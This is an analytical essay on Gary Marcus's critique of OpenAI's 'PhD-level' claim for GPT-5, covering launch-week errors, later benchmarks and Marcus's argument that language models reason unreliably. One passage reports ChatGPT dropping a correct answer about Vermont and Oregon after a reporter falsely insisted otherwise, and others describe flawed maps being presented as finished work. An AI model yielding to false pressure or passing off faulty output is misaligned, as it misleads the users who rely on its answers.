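# Gary Marcus's case against "PhD-level" AI claims and the GPT-5 launch

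## The "PhD-level" claim, the GPT-5 launch and Gary Marcus

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train LLMs further to make them useful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the launch livestream by comparing his company's models to people at different stages of education. GPT-3 had been "sort of like talking to a high school student", he said, according to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, and GPT-4 was maybe a college student. With GPT-5, he said, the user was talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need ...", as quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* (2025).

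The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the same day, and again at length on 9 August, that GPT-5 was another incremental model with the same faults as its predecessors. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that human thought depends on operations over symbols and variables, much as algebra does, and that the neural networks popular at the time could not reliably carry them out.

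He is now better known as a critic of scaling, the practice of improving models with more data, more computing power and larger networks. He disputes the belief that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across nearly all mental tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus recalls that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described GPT-3 as "a fluent spouter of bullshit" in 2020, and that Altman had recently called him a "troll". He was still a critic in September 2026, when PBS News interviewed him for *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). That month he also conceded, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus,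 2026), that a later OpenAI model looked "pretty impressive".

### What "PhD-level" can mean

"PhD-level" has no fixed meaning, and much of the quarrel comes from people using it for different things. In its narrowest sense, it means that a model scores well on exam questions of graduate difficulty. OpenAI had solid numbers to support that claim. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives a score of 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, the slowest and most thorough version, on GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

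"PhD-level" can also mean that someone brings a real question to the model and gets back roughly what a specialist would have said. The evidence for this was thinner. On an internal test of knowledge work in over 40 occupations, OpenAI rated GPT-5 "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases", which leaves the other half. That result also needed the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before it answers. (The occupations included law, logistics and sales, so it isn't obvious that a PhD is the right yardstick for them at all.)

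Specialists are also dependable. A client can hand one a whole job, including the dull and easy parts, and check the result only lightly. Exam results are decent evidence of dependability in people because human skills tend to occur together. Someone who can defend a physics thesis can also count, read a chart and notice when a question makes no sense. Marcus and OpenAI's admirers disagree about whether the same is true of language models. A GPQA score can't settle the disagreement because GPQA has no easy questions.

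Altman's words invite people to read "PhD-level" as a claim about dependability. "Anything" and "on demand" describe somebody to rely on, as does his promise, later in the same speech, of "an entire team of PhD level experts in your pocket". He had been a little more careful at the press briefing the day before, where, Goldman reports, he said that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic". A claim about how a conversation feels can be true even if quite a few of the answers are wrong, but in the livestream Altman dropped "feels" and added "legitimate".

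Marcus's attack is also about dependability, and he spends little time on the exam scores. In *GPT-5*, his essay of 9 August, he writes that he would have been impressed by a system that went a week without users finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors and hallucinations". A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. His test is hard to pass, because some 700 million people use ChatGPT each week, but it measures the dependability Altman had advertised.

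### Earlier uses of the phrase, and Hassabis's objection

Altman was not the first at OpenAI to compare its models to people at different stages of education. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth's engineering school that computers might show PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in the coming years (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). Asked for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", or about the end of 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*, she compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. Fourteen months later, Altman compared GPT-3, by then five years old, to a high school student. The discrepancy suggests that neither of them based the comparison on measurement.

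OpenAI had made a more measured claim in September 2024 about o1, its first reasoning model (a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers). For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take GPQA Diamond, a selection from the same question set, and o1 outscored them. It got 77.3% right on a single try, compared with 50.6% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI added a caveat that was missing from the 2025 livestream. It said the result did not mean that o1 was "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that it was better at some of the problems a PhD ought to solve. The model's scores on the exam also varied by subject, with 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry.

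Elon Musk went further in July 2025, when his company xAI released Grok 4. He said the model was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) also reports that he limited the claim to academic questions and admitted that Grok 4 "may lack common sense" at times. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him without the limit: "better than PhD level in everything". Murati, OpenAI's researchers and even Musk had each qualified the phrase in some way, but Altman did not at the launch.

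A month later, Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, objected to some competitors calling today's systems PhD intelligences. "I think that's a nonsense", he said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post as *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said the systems had some PhD-level capabilities but lacked the consistency of a general intelligence, which would perform at that level across the board. Current chatbots could still make mistakes in high-school maths or simple counting if a user put the question a certain way.

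Hassabis runs a rival lab, which is a reason to treat his criticism with some caution, but not much, because Google sells the same kind of system and his remark about "today's chat bots" made no exception for it. He named no company. Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* describes OpenAI as "lying" in its headline, which is more than Hassabis said.

His objection to the label is very close to Marcus's, but he is more optimistic about the field. In the same interview he denied that progress was flattening, said that his lab still saw "a huge rate of progress", and guessed that AGI was five to ten years away, with perhaps one or two breakthroughs still needed.

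### What GPT-5 was

It isn't clear which model or models Altman's sentence referred to, because "GPT-5" was the name for several. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists them with the older models they succeeded. A fast model replaced GPT-4o and answered most questions, while a slower reasoning model, "GPT-5 thinking", replaced o3. Smaller versions of both were used after a user reached the usage limit, and a pro setting used extra computing power for parallel attempts.

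In ChatGPT, a software router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the question called for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". On the livestream, OpenAI's staff listed image generation among the existing tools that would keep working with GPT-5. Marcus mentions people who defended GPT-5's bad drawings by saying that an older model had made them. He found this a weak excuse for such a heavily advertised product.

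Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, quickly saw a problem with the router. Willison (2025) quotes him on 9 August as saying that unless users paid and knew to pick the Thinking or Pro version, they sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available", and that the router could switch between them in the middle of a conversation. He pointed to the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where GPT-5 came first at high reasoning effort but ranked below GPT-4.1, one of the models it was replacing, at minimal effort.

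OpenAI's small print fits Marcus's point. The company ran the evaluations in its announcement at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. So the people reading the scores and the people posting the mistakes were often looking at different models. This weakens OpenAI's claim, because Altman had promised an expert to everyone, including free users, yet ChatGPT could switch to a less capable model mid-conversation under the same name. It also weakens the critics' case, because a silly answer from the fast model is weak evidence about the limits of the best one.

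The router also broke on launch day. In a post of 8 August that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" was down for "a chunk of the day", so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". This may well explain some of the first day's glaring errors, but outsiders had no good way to tell which ones, because ChatGPT did not yet show clearly which model had answered. Altman promised to fix that too.

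### The launch week

OpenAI's presenters caused the first embarrassment when they showed a bar chart of coding scores during the livestream. The bar for GPT-5's 52.8% was nearly twice as tall as the bars for o3's 69.1% and GPT-4o's 30.8%, which were the same height. Landymore, in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, took this for an attempt to pass off a worse score as a better one. That seems too harsh. The bars were drawn wrong, but 52.8% was GPT-5's score with reasoning off, and OpenAI's announcement gives 74.9% with it on, which beats o3. Altman called the chart "a mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. Marcus wondered whether GPT-5 had made them, but OpenAI did not say.

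That evening, Marcus reports, OpenAI's chances of having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The bettors were right to doubt OpenAI, since Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that the market settled for Google. But according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, "best" meant the top score on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Those votes don't measure expertise, let alone dependability.

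Users posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in maths and geography, including maps with invented place names. Others were angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived. By Marcus's count, about 3,000 people signed a petition to get an older model back, and OpenAI restored it within days.

Marcus rightly counts the petition among the signs that GPT-5 had disappointed. But the outcry that Roytburg (2025) describes in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* was about the model's personality, not about bugs or whether it performed at PhD level. People missed GPT-4o's warmth, compared the new model to an "overworked secretary" and, in one case, mourned an "only friend".

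A week after the launch, Altman invited reporters to dinner in San Francisco. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he told them, according to The Verge, as quoted by Roytburg. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, which relies on handwritten notes taken in a loud restaurant, has "definitely" instead of "totally". Altman was talking about cutting people off from models they were attached to, a narrower admission than the headlines suggested, and he did not withdraw the comparison with a PhD. He also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

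### Marcus's two essays

Marcus had published his first reaction, *GPT-5 hot take*, on launch day as a list of bullet points. He granted "Good progress on many fronts", liked the pricing, and left real-world performance as an open question. But he wrote that GPT-5 was "obviously not AGI" and "still part of the pack". His example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, on which Grok 4 did better. OpenAI had left that comparison out of the livestream, which made the whole benchmark presentation look like marketing to Marcus.

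The essay of 9 August, whose full title also calls GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", is longer and much angrier, but it concedes more than its reputation suggests. Marcus had tried GPT-5 for about an hour, and it got several of his first queries right but failed badly once he turned to images. He called it "not a terrible model" and said it might be a moderate improvement, and cheaper. He also admitted that he had wrongly assumed OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

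Marcus countered this claim with the week's errors in chess, reading and summarizing, and labelled drawings, which he argued were the same kinds of error that earlier models had made. He wrote that GPT-4 was generally agreed to be a radical advance on GPT-3, while GPT-5 was "barely better" than Grok 4, which was a month older. He also wrote that OpenAI was valued at $300 billion or more despite having no profit and no clear technical lead. He took a new study from Arizona State University as proof that the errors had a common cause. He concluded that "Pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI" and that researchers should give a chance to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. The essay drew over 163,000 views. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that he wrote "My work here is truly done" on X.

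The essay makes two arguments that need different evidence. The argument about scaling needs a trend over several generations of models, and a single launch is a poor substitute, particularly this one. Much of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4 came from training models to reason and letting them compute for longer before answering. OpenAI had written in 2024 that the limits of this method "differ substantially" from those of making the basic network bigger. Axios also judged the reasoning part of GPT-5 a much larger step forward than the fast part that many users met first.

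Refuting the claim that GPT-5 is "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" requires far less proof. It takes only one ordinary subject in which GPT-5 keeps making mistakes no specialist would make, and by the first weekend users had found several possible examples.

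## The errors in maps, lists and diagrams, and what they show

Most of these examples were maps, lists and labelled drawings. Marcus made a few himself, and journalists, academics and ordinary users made the rest. Two of Marcus's tests are older than GPT-5, so they aren't evidence against it, but they show what he was looking for.

### Marcus's own tests

In early February 2025, six months before the launch, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of income and population in the United States. He writes in *ChatGPT in Shambles* that the first lines looked so good he wondered whether he had been unfair to the technology. Then he noticed that more than half the states were missing. When he complained, ChatGPT apologized and produced a longer list without Alaska, which it restored after another query. He then asked how many vowels were in the name of each Canadian province. ChatGPT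 gave British Columbia nine (it has six) and counted the h in "Northwest" as a vowel. It got British Columbia right on the third try.

In *ChatGPT Blows Mapmaking 101*, Marcus describes asking ChatGPT for a map of the states with major ports and above-average income. He doesn't name the model, but a reader's comment suggests that this was probably in the spring of 2025. The first map highlighted Illinois, which wasn't in the data table ChatGPT had just shown him. Florida was on the first map but not the second, and the third left out the whole west coast. He ended up with five different maps, and by his account none was quite right. They all came from one system in one conversation, so their differences are harder to excuse than those between two human mapmakers, who might fairly disagree about what counts as a "major port". The first map also contradicted ChatGPT's own table, which is a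 worse failure than a misspelled label.

GPT-5 began making errors when Marcus turned to images. His essay of 9 August includes a labelled drawing, evidently of a bicycle, since he remarks that most PhDs in mechanical engineering, and anybody in a bike shop, could do better. The previous December, he and Ernest Davis had written about the same weakness, the relation of parts to wholes in generated images. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5 flunks Kindergarten test despite PhD-level promise*, he also posted that GPT-5 had "failed a kindergarten-level task". On 28 August he shared two pictures from his attempts to learn about cars and remarked that ChatGPT was "such a good tutor".

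Marcus used the car pictures again in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (2025), his New York Times essay of 3 September, to support a much bigger claim than that ChatGPT draws badly. He writes that even very large models "still don't fully understand the concepts they are exposed to", and that this is why they sometimes botch answers or produce absurd drawings.

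### Other people's tests of GPT-5

The "Onegon" map came from a test that The Register, a technology news site, published on 8 August. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025) quotes it at length. The Register asked GPT-5 to "generate a map of the USA with each state named." The shapes and sizes of the states were right, but only Montana and Kansas were named correctly. Oregon was labelled "Onegon", Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota "Ternia". The Register then asked for a timeline of all the presidents, and GPT-5 drew one with 26 names, many of them invented. It showed the fourth president as "Willian H. Brusen", living in the White House in 1991. A map of South America was better, according to Briefly's *GPT-5 makes up presidents, states when asked to draw*. It had the largest countries right but labelled Ecuador "Felizio".

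Other testers found similar errors. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5, asked for a map of France with its 12 most populous cities, left out Paris and included the much smaller Orléans. Gary Smith, writing in Mind Matters (2025), asked for a picture of a possum with five body parts labelled. The possum was fine, but four of the five labels were wrong, with the nose label pointing to a leg and the tail label to a foot. When Smith later tried to repeat the test, he typed "posse" by mistake and got a mislabelled posse. GPT-5's corrections made it worse. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) collects these pictures and adds a cat and a human hand from September, also with absurd labels.

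In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*, a reporter on the free plan tested GPT-5 without images, asking how many US states have the letter R in their names. ChatGPT gave the right total, 21, but its list included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota. When the reporter queried Minnesota, ChatGPT removed it and cut the total to 20. The reporter then falsely insisted that Vermont has no R, and ChatGPT agreed. It made the same mistake with Oregon, but would not accept that Alaska has an R, however hard the reporter pushed. Rival systems did no better on the original question, with Grok counting 24 states and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash counting 34.

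Keegan (2025), writing for Sherwood News, found similar posts from launch day. ChatGPT gave one user a list of states with an R that included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. It then offered, unprompted, to put the list on a map, and the map was also a mess.

### Right in a list, wrong on a map

Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log posts, ran the most useful of these tests because he asked for the same facts in two forms. He gave GPT-5 The Register's map prompt word for word and got a somewhat better map. It had more of the names right, but it labeled North Dakota "MOROTA", South Carolina "SOLTH CARRUNA" and Florida "FEORDA". When he asked for a list of the states with their capitals and areas in square miles, GPT-5 got everything right.

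So GPT-5 had the names available. A student who doesn't know the states will put a real name in the wrong place or leave a blank, and a person who can spell Florida in a list won't write "FEORDA" on a map. One of Liberman's readers, Gregory Kusnick, suggested that the system was producing pixels that look roughly like the text on a map, without treating that text as words. That would explain why so many of the false names are nearly pronounceable and appear where a name should be.

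Liberman had a similar experience with a timeline of the presidents. ChatGPT wrote that the timeline contained "incorrect and fictional names" and offered to do better, but the second version listed the most recent president as "TRUMPP JOE". Liberman kept accepting the offer and gave up after the eighth picture. Describing the fault correctly in text did not help ChatGPT correct the drawing.

In September he uploaded an existing picture for GPT-5 to label, and it did much better, although a reader complained that the label for a hand pointed at an empty spot. Chatbots were already better at text than at pictures before GPT-5. On 5 August, two days before the launch, Pepinsky (2025), in *Gen AI Draws Terrible Maps of Southeast Asia*, gave a chatbot's written summary of the region's language families an A-minus but found the maps terrible.

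In people, these skills usually go together. Liberman said he would expect a psychology undergraduate to do the opposite of GPT-5 and produce a very bad drawing with the labels in the right places. The misspelled maps are therefore poor evidence about what GPT-5 could recall, though understanding may be a different matter. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) asks whether tests of factual recall overlook deeper questions of understanding, and a perfect list of state capitals doesn't show whether a model understands geography.

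The maps are damning evidence about the product, though. A geographer who can't draw will say so and offer a list instead. ChatGPT offered one user an unrequested map, and it presented the results to everyone as finished work. Liberman wondered why OpenAI didn't just have it politely decline to make labelled images. Knowing one's limits is a large part of being dependable, and it is the part that lets a client check the work only lightly.

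### Excuses and explanations

Some defenders replied that GPT-5 hadn't drawn the pictures. ChatGPT passed drawing requests to a separate, older image generator, so they argued that a bad map reveals nothing about how well GPT-5 can think. This objection has considerable merit, but GPT-5 had all the necessary skills available and combined them badly. Kenny Easwaran, another of Liberman's readers, pointed out that the system could have made an image first, then written a list of body parts, and then used a labelling tool to match the two.

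Marcus dismissed this excuse in his essay of 9 August, writing that the new model was supposed to be "tantamount to AGI" and "fully multimodal", meaning that it could handle images as well as text. He is right about the product, because Altman had offered an expert in anything and a customer has no reason to care which component failed. But this answer doesn't support the bigger claim in the New York Times essay. If a separate generator made the drawings, and GPT-5 could write out the same facts correctly, the drawings can't show that GPT-5 fails to understand cars or bicycles.

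Gizmodo's test didn't involve an image generator, so that can't explain the errors. The usual explanation is that LLMs process text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter. The reporter accepts this up to a point, and quotes a friend's remark that nobody would ask a calculator to identify a color. Tokens reasonably explain a miscount, but not why ChatGPT correctly explained where the R in Vermont was and then dropped that answer when the reporter flatly denied it. A specialist who abandons a right answer because a client sounds confident is not much use, so this error damages Altman's claim more than any other from the launch.

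The February tables have a different weakness. Marcus made them with free ChatGPT, which at the time meant GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 without a reasoning mode. A week later, one of his critics gave the same request to the reasoning model o1, which came with a $20-a-month subscription. o1 listed all 50 states and added the population densities without trouble, while GPT-4o again left states out. The critic tested the vowels with US states instead of Canadian provinces, so the repeat wasn't exact, but o1 managed that too. The critic acknowledged that the data probably still contained some mistakes.

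The errors Marcus reported were real, but they came from one model, and OpenAI was already selling a better one. He could fairly answer that a company is responsible for what it gives people for free. But he had set out to test how close the whole field was to AGI, and free ChatGPT wasn't a fair measure of that.

Scott Alexander made a more general version of this complaint in 2022. *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle. A new model does amazing things, and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial ones. A few months or years later, a bigger model handles those, and the critics find slightly less trivial failures. Alexander tested this on Marcus's own examples. In 2020, Marcus had published nine prompts that GPT-2 failed. An advanced version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right, depending on how strictly Alexander marked. On six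 prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, it scored 4.5. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had fixed Marcus's examples by hand.

This is good evidence that a trivial failure in one model needn't be a permanent limit. The comparison favors the newer model a little, because Alexander retested only questions that an earlier model had got wrong, so the score could hardly go down. He wrote that Marcus might still be right that GPT models lack some human kind of intelligence, but that none of the examples "speak to that hidden quality".

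On the day GPT-5 launched, users laughed at its attempts to count the letters in "blueberry". Two days later, Marcus noted that some of those problems were gone. A fix that quick can't have come from a bigger model, but the repair of ChatGPT's router might explain it. But labelled drawings, which Marcus and Davis had complained about in December 2024, still had errors in August 2025.

### Tests in 2026

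Labelled drawings have continued to contain errors since then, though the evidence is anecdotal. In January 2026, The Map Room's *Londonist Asks ChatGPT to Draw Maps* reported that a newsletter writer had asked ChatGPT for historical maps of London and called the labels "so bizarre that I don't know where to begin".

A more public error followed in July, when the US State Department showed a map of Africa with every country in the wrong place at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro. The Reuters story *A US government map of Africa mislabeled every country* (Donati, 2026) reports that the image carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools. The department took "full responsibility" and blamed a team member who had changed the slides in a hurry. *US Govt Map of Africa Mislabels Every Country At Global Conference* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the map put Nigeria in the Sahara. A reader of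 Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) compared the map with an atlas and found that its coloured areas looked like river and lake basins, so the shapes probably weren't countries. Liberman concluded that AI systems "still can't label diagrams", which may be too sweeping a claim to base on one slide whose prompt is unknown.

A collection of bad maps can't show how often models fail, because people only post the bad ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tried to measure the rate. They started with widely shared social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They left out image generation because text answers are easier to grade objectively. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

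The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, each with one original and three close variants. To be included, an original had to be easy for people and absurd for an advanced model to miss, and at least one of five recent models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers then tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4%.

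Much of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four right answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So the lower figure mostly shows how a small error rate adds up for somebody who relies on the model repeatedly. The questions are also ones that models tend to miss, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions should be lower. These scores are good, and far better than the launch-week posts about GPT-5 suggested. But Marcus's test for an impressive system was a week without ridiculous mistakes, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a much lower error rate would produce plenty of them every week.

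Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Models score much worse on harder tests of vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 did best of six models, solving 9 of 85 visual problems, while three people averaged 96%. All six models failed every question that involved counting tangled loops. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, leads on 11 of the 21 abilities in *HumanSightBench* (2026), but on 62% of that benchmark's counting questions, every model gave a wrong answer.

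Even in vision, the weakness appears only in some tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgments, such as which objects are near each other. GPT-6 Astra beat people by 94% to 87% on questions about relative position and by 86% to 71% on questions about whether things were within a certain distance. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

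These results suggest that the simple errors of 2026 come more from perception than from reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missed inferences about things the picture only implied, and 5% to abstract reasoning. A test made of pictures will produce many visual errors, but most errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were also visual, even though many of its questions have no picture. Marcus's main argument is about reasoning, so he needs better evidence for it than mislabelled maps.

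## Marcus's argument that language models reason unreliably

At the end of his August essay, Marcus turned from GPT-5's blunders to what he called "the real news", the reasoning study from Arizona State University. He thought it vindicated something he had been saying for nearly 30 years. Set out as a list, his argument has roughly five premises:

1. Neural networks cope badly with distribution shift, a difference between the cases they saw in training and the cases they meet later.
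2. Today's LLMs share this weakness.
3. They therefore lack dependable world models (stable internal representations of things and their relations, which a system can update and reason from), and this produces broken reasoning and hallucinations.
4. An expert must be dependable.
5. Scaling alone will not fix any of this, so AI needs explicit symbols and world models.

If all five hold, no LLM will become a PhD-level expert just by getting bigger, however well it does in exams.

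### Premise 1: networks generalize poorly outside their training

The cleanest and oldest evidence comes from *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), in which Marcus trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned this easily. He then trained a network on only the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he gave it ten ones, an odd number, it returned nine ones and a zero.

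In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the reissued *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) gives a four-digit version of the problem. The training examples are 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110 and 0000 → 0000, and the test input is 1111. People he asked answered 1111, but the network usually gave 1110.

The reason lies in backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks. It changes each connection by this amount:

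learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

During training, the input unit for the last digit was always 0, so the product that determines changes to its connections was also 0, and they never changed. The output unit for the last digit always had a target of 0, so it learned to stay off. The other three output units learned to copy, but this didn't help the fourth because backpropagation adjusts the connections into each output unit without using the other units' targets.

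Marcus points out that people don't infer 1110, though it isn't a mathematical mistake, because no training example ended in 1. Changing the learning rate, the number of units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. Practice with the last digit on another task didn't help either. One network learned to invert all 16 four-digit strings and then to copy the even ones, but it still couldn't copy 1111.

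This result is solid but narrower than the premise, since it applies to networks that spread one number over several units and train each connection separately. In the same chapter, Marcus describes a network that copies numbers it has never seen, because a single input unit represents the whole number and connects to a single output unit with a strength of 1. LLMs differ in design from his 1998 networks. They use the same weights at every position in a text, and a mechanism called attention lets them carry a word from one place to another. In 1998 Marcus also trained a network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and found that it couldn't finish "a blicket is a". Current chatbots finish it easily, and do the same with a newly invented word. The old proof doesn't apply to LLMs, so he needs separate evidence that they have the old weakness.

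### Premise 2: today's models share the weakness

*"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a language model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that its developers had trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, while a pocket calculator gets them all right. The model's accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer. Marcus concluded that the model relied on similarity to its training examples and had never learned what multiplication is.

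The Arizona State study examines chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, suspected that these steps imitate the training data, and they tested this with artificial problems using four-letter strings. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the last letter to the front, so ABCD becomes DABC. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate string.

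The model solved every problem that used combinations from its training. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four combinations and tested it on the fourth, which applied the 13-letter shift twice. It got 0.01% of the problems right. It produced the correct intermediate string every time but got the last step wrong, following the most similar combination in its training. Two shifts of 13 return every letter to where it started, so the right answer was the original string, which the model failed to copy, much like the networks of 1998. After training only on four-letter strings, the model also scored zero on strings of three or five letters.

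But the model was a tiny GPT-2-style network with four layers and 32 hidden dimensions, which the team trained from scratch on these strings alone. (The smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019 had 12 layers and 768 dimensions.) Models of other sizes gave similar results, but the team had trained those itself too. The introduction includes an anecdote about Google's Gemini, which worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal one. Marcus wrote, incorrectly, that the team had shown that "exactly the same thing was true even in the latest, greatest models". Zhao and colleagues assert that their findings extend to large models, but their experiments don't test this.

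Their mathematics doesn't fill the gap either. They prove that

error on new cases ≤ error in training + Λ × Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

where Δ measures how far the new cases differ from the training data and Λ is a constant. This is a ceiling on the error. The ceiling rises with Δ, but a model could make no errors at all underneath it.

The study also contains a result that helps the other side. The model quickly learned the missing combination after further training on it with only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, because it only slightly widens the range of familiar cases. LLM developers could reply that they have patched in most of what people have ever written. Whether that is enough depends on how often users ask for something really new, which outsiders can't tell because the labs don't publish their training data. This also makes the distribution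 shift theory hard to test on commercial models, because when one succeeds, a critic can always suppose that it had seen something similar.

Apple's researchers provide better evidence because they tested real products. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one piece at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight.

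On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and giving the reasoning models the algorithm did not prevent this. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left.

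Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied to Apple's paper the same month, with Anthropic's Claude Opus doing most of the writing. The most damaging objection is that Apple's team marked models down for failing to solve a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens run out at 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials.

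The river-crossing objection is decisive for that puzzle. The objection about output space is much weaker, because most models failed before nine disks, where the whole answer takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that the models chose to stop early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the failures. The program is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses and a model could write the solution largely from memory.

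Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), and their results partly supported each side. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the models succeeded with over 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve it in stages.

The reasoning models of early 2025 broke down on long tasks even when they could output the rule correctly. I hesitate to call this distribution shift, though, because the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks is a familiar puzzle.

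Rare errors can add up to the same collapse. A solver that gets 99.9% of its tokens right has less than a 1% chance of producing 5,000 tokens without an error (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

### Premise 3: no dependable world model, hence hallucination

Marcus thinks that language models make mistakes because they have no proper model of what they are talking about. When Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they had found the positions of cities encoded inside a language model, Marcus accepted the data but noted that the encoded positions put quite a few North American cities in the Atlantic. Ernest Davis suggested to him that such a map could be tested as a world model by checking whether the system uses those positions when asked for the distance between two cities, and bet that it didn't.

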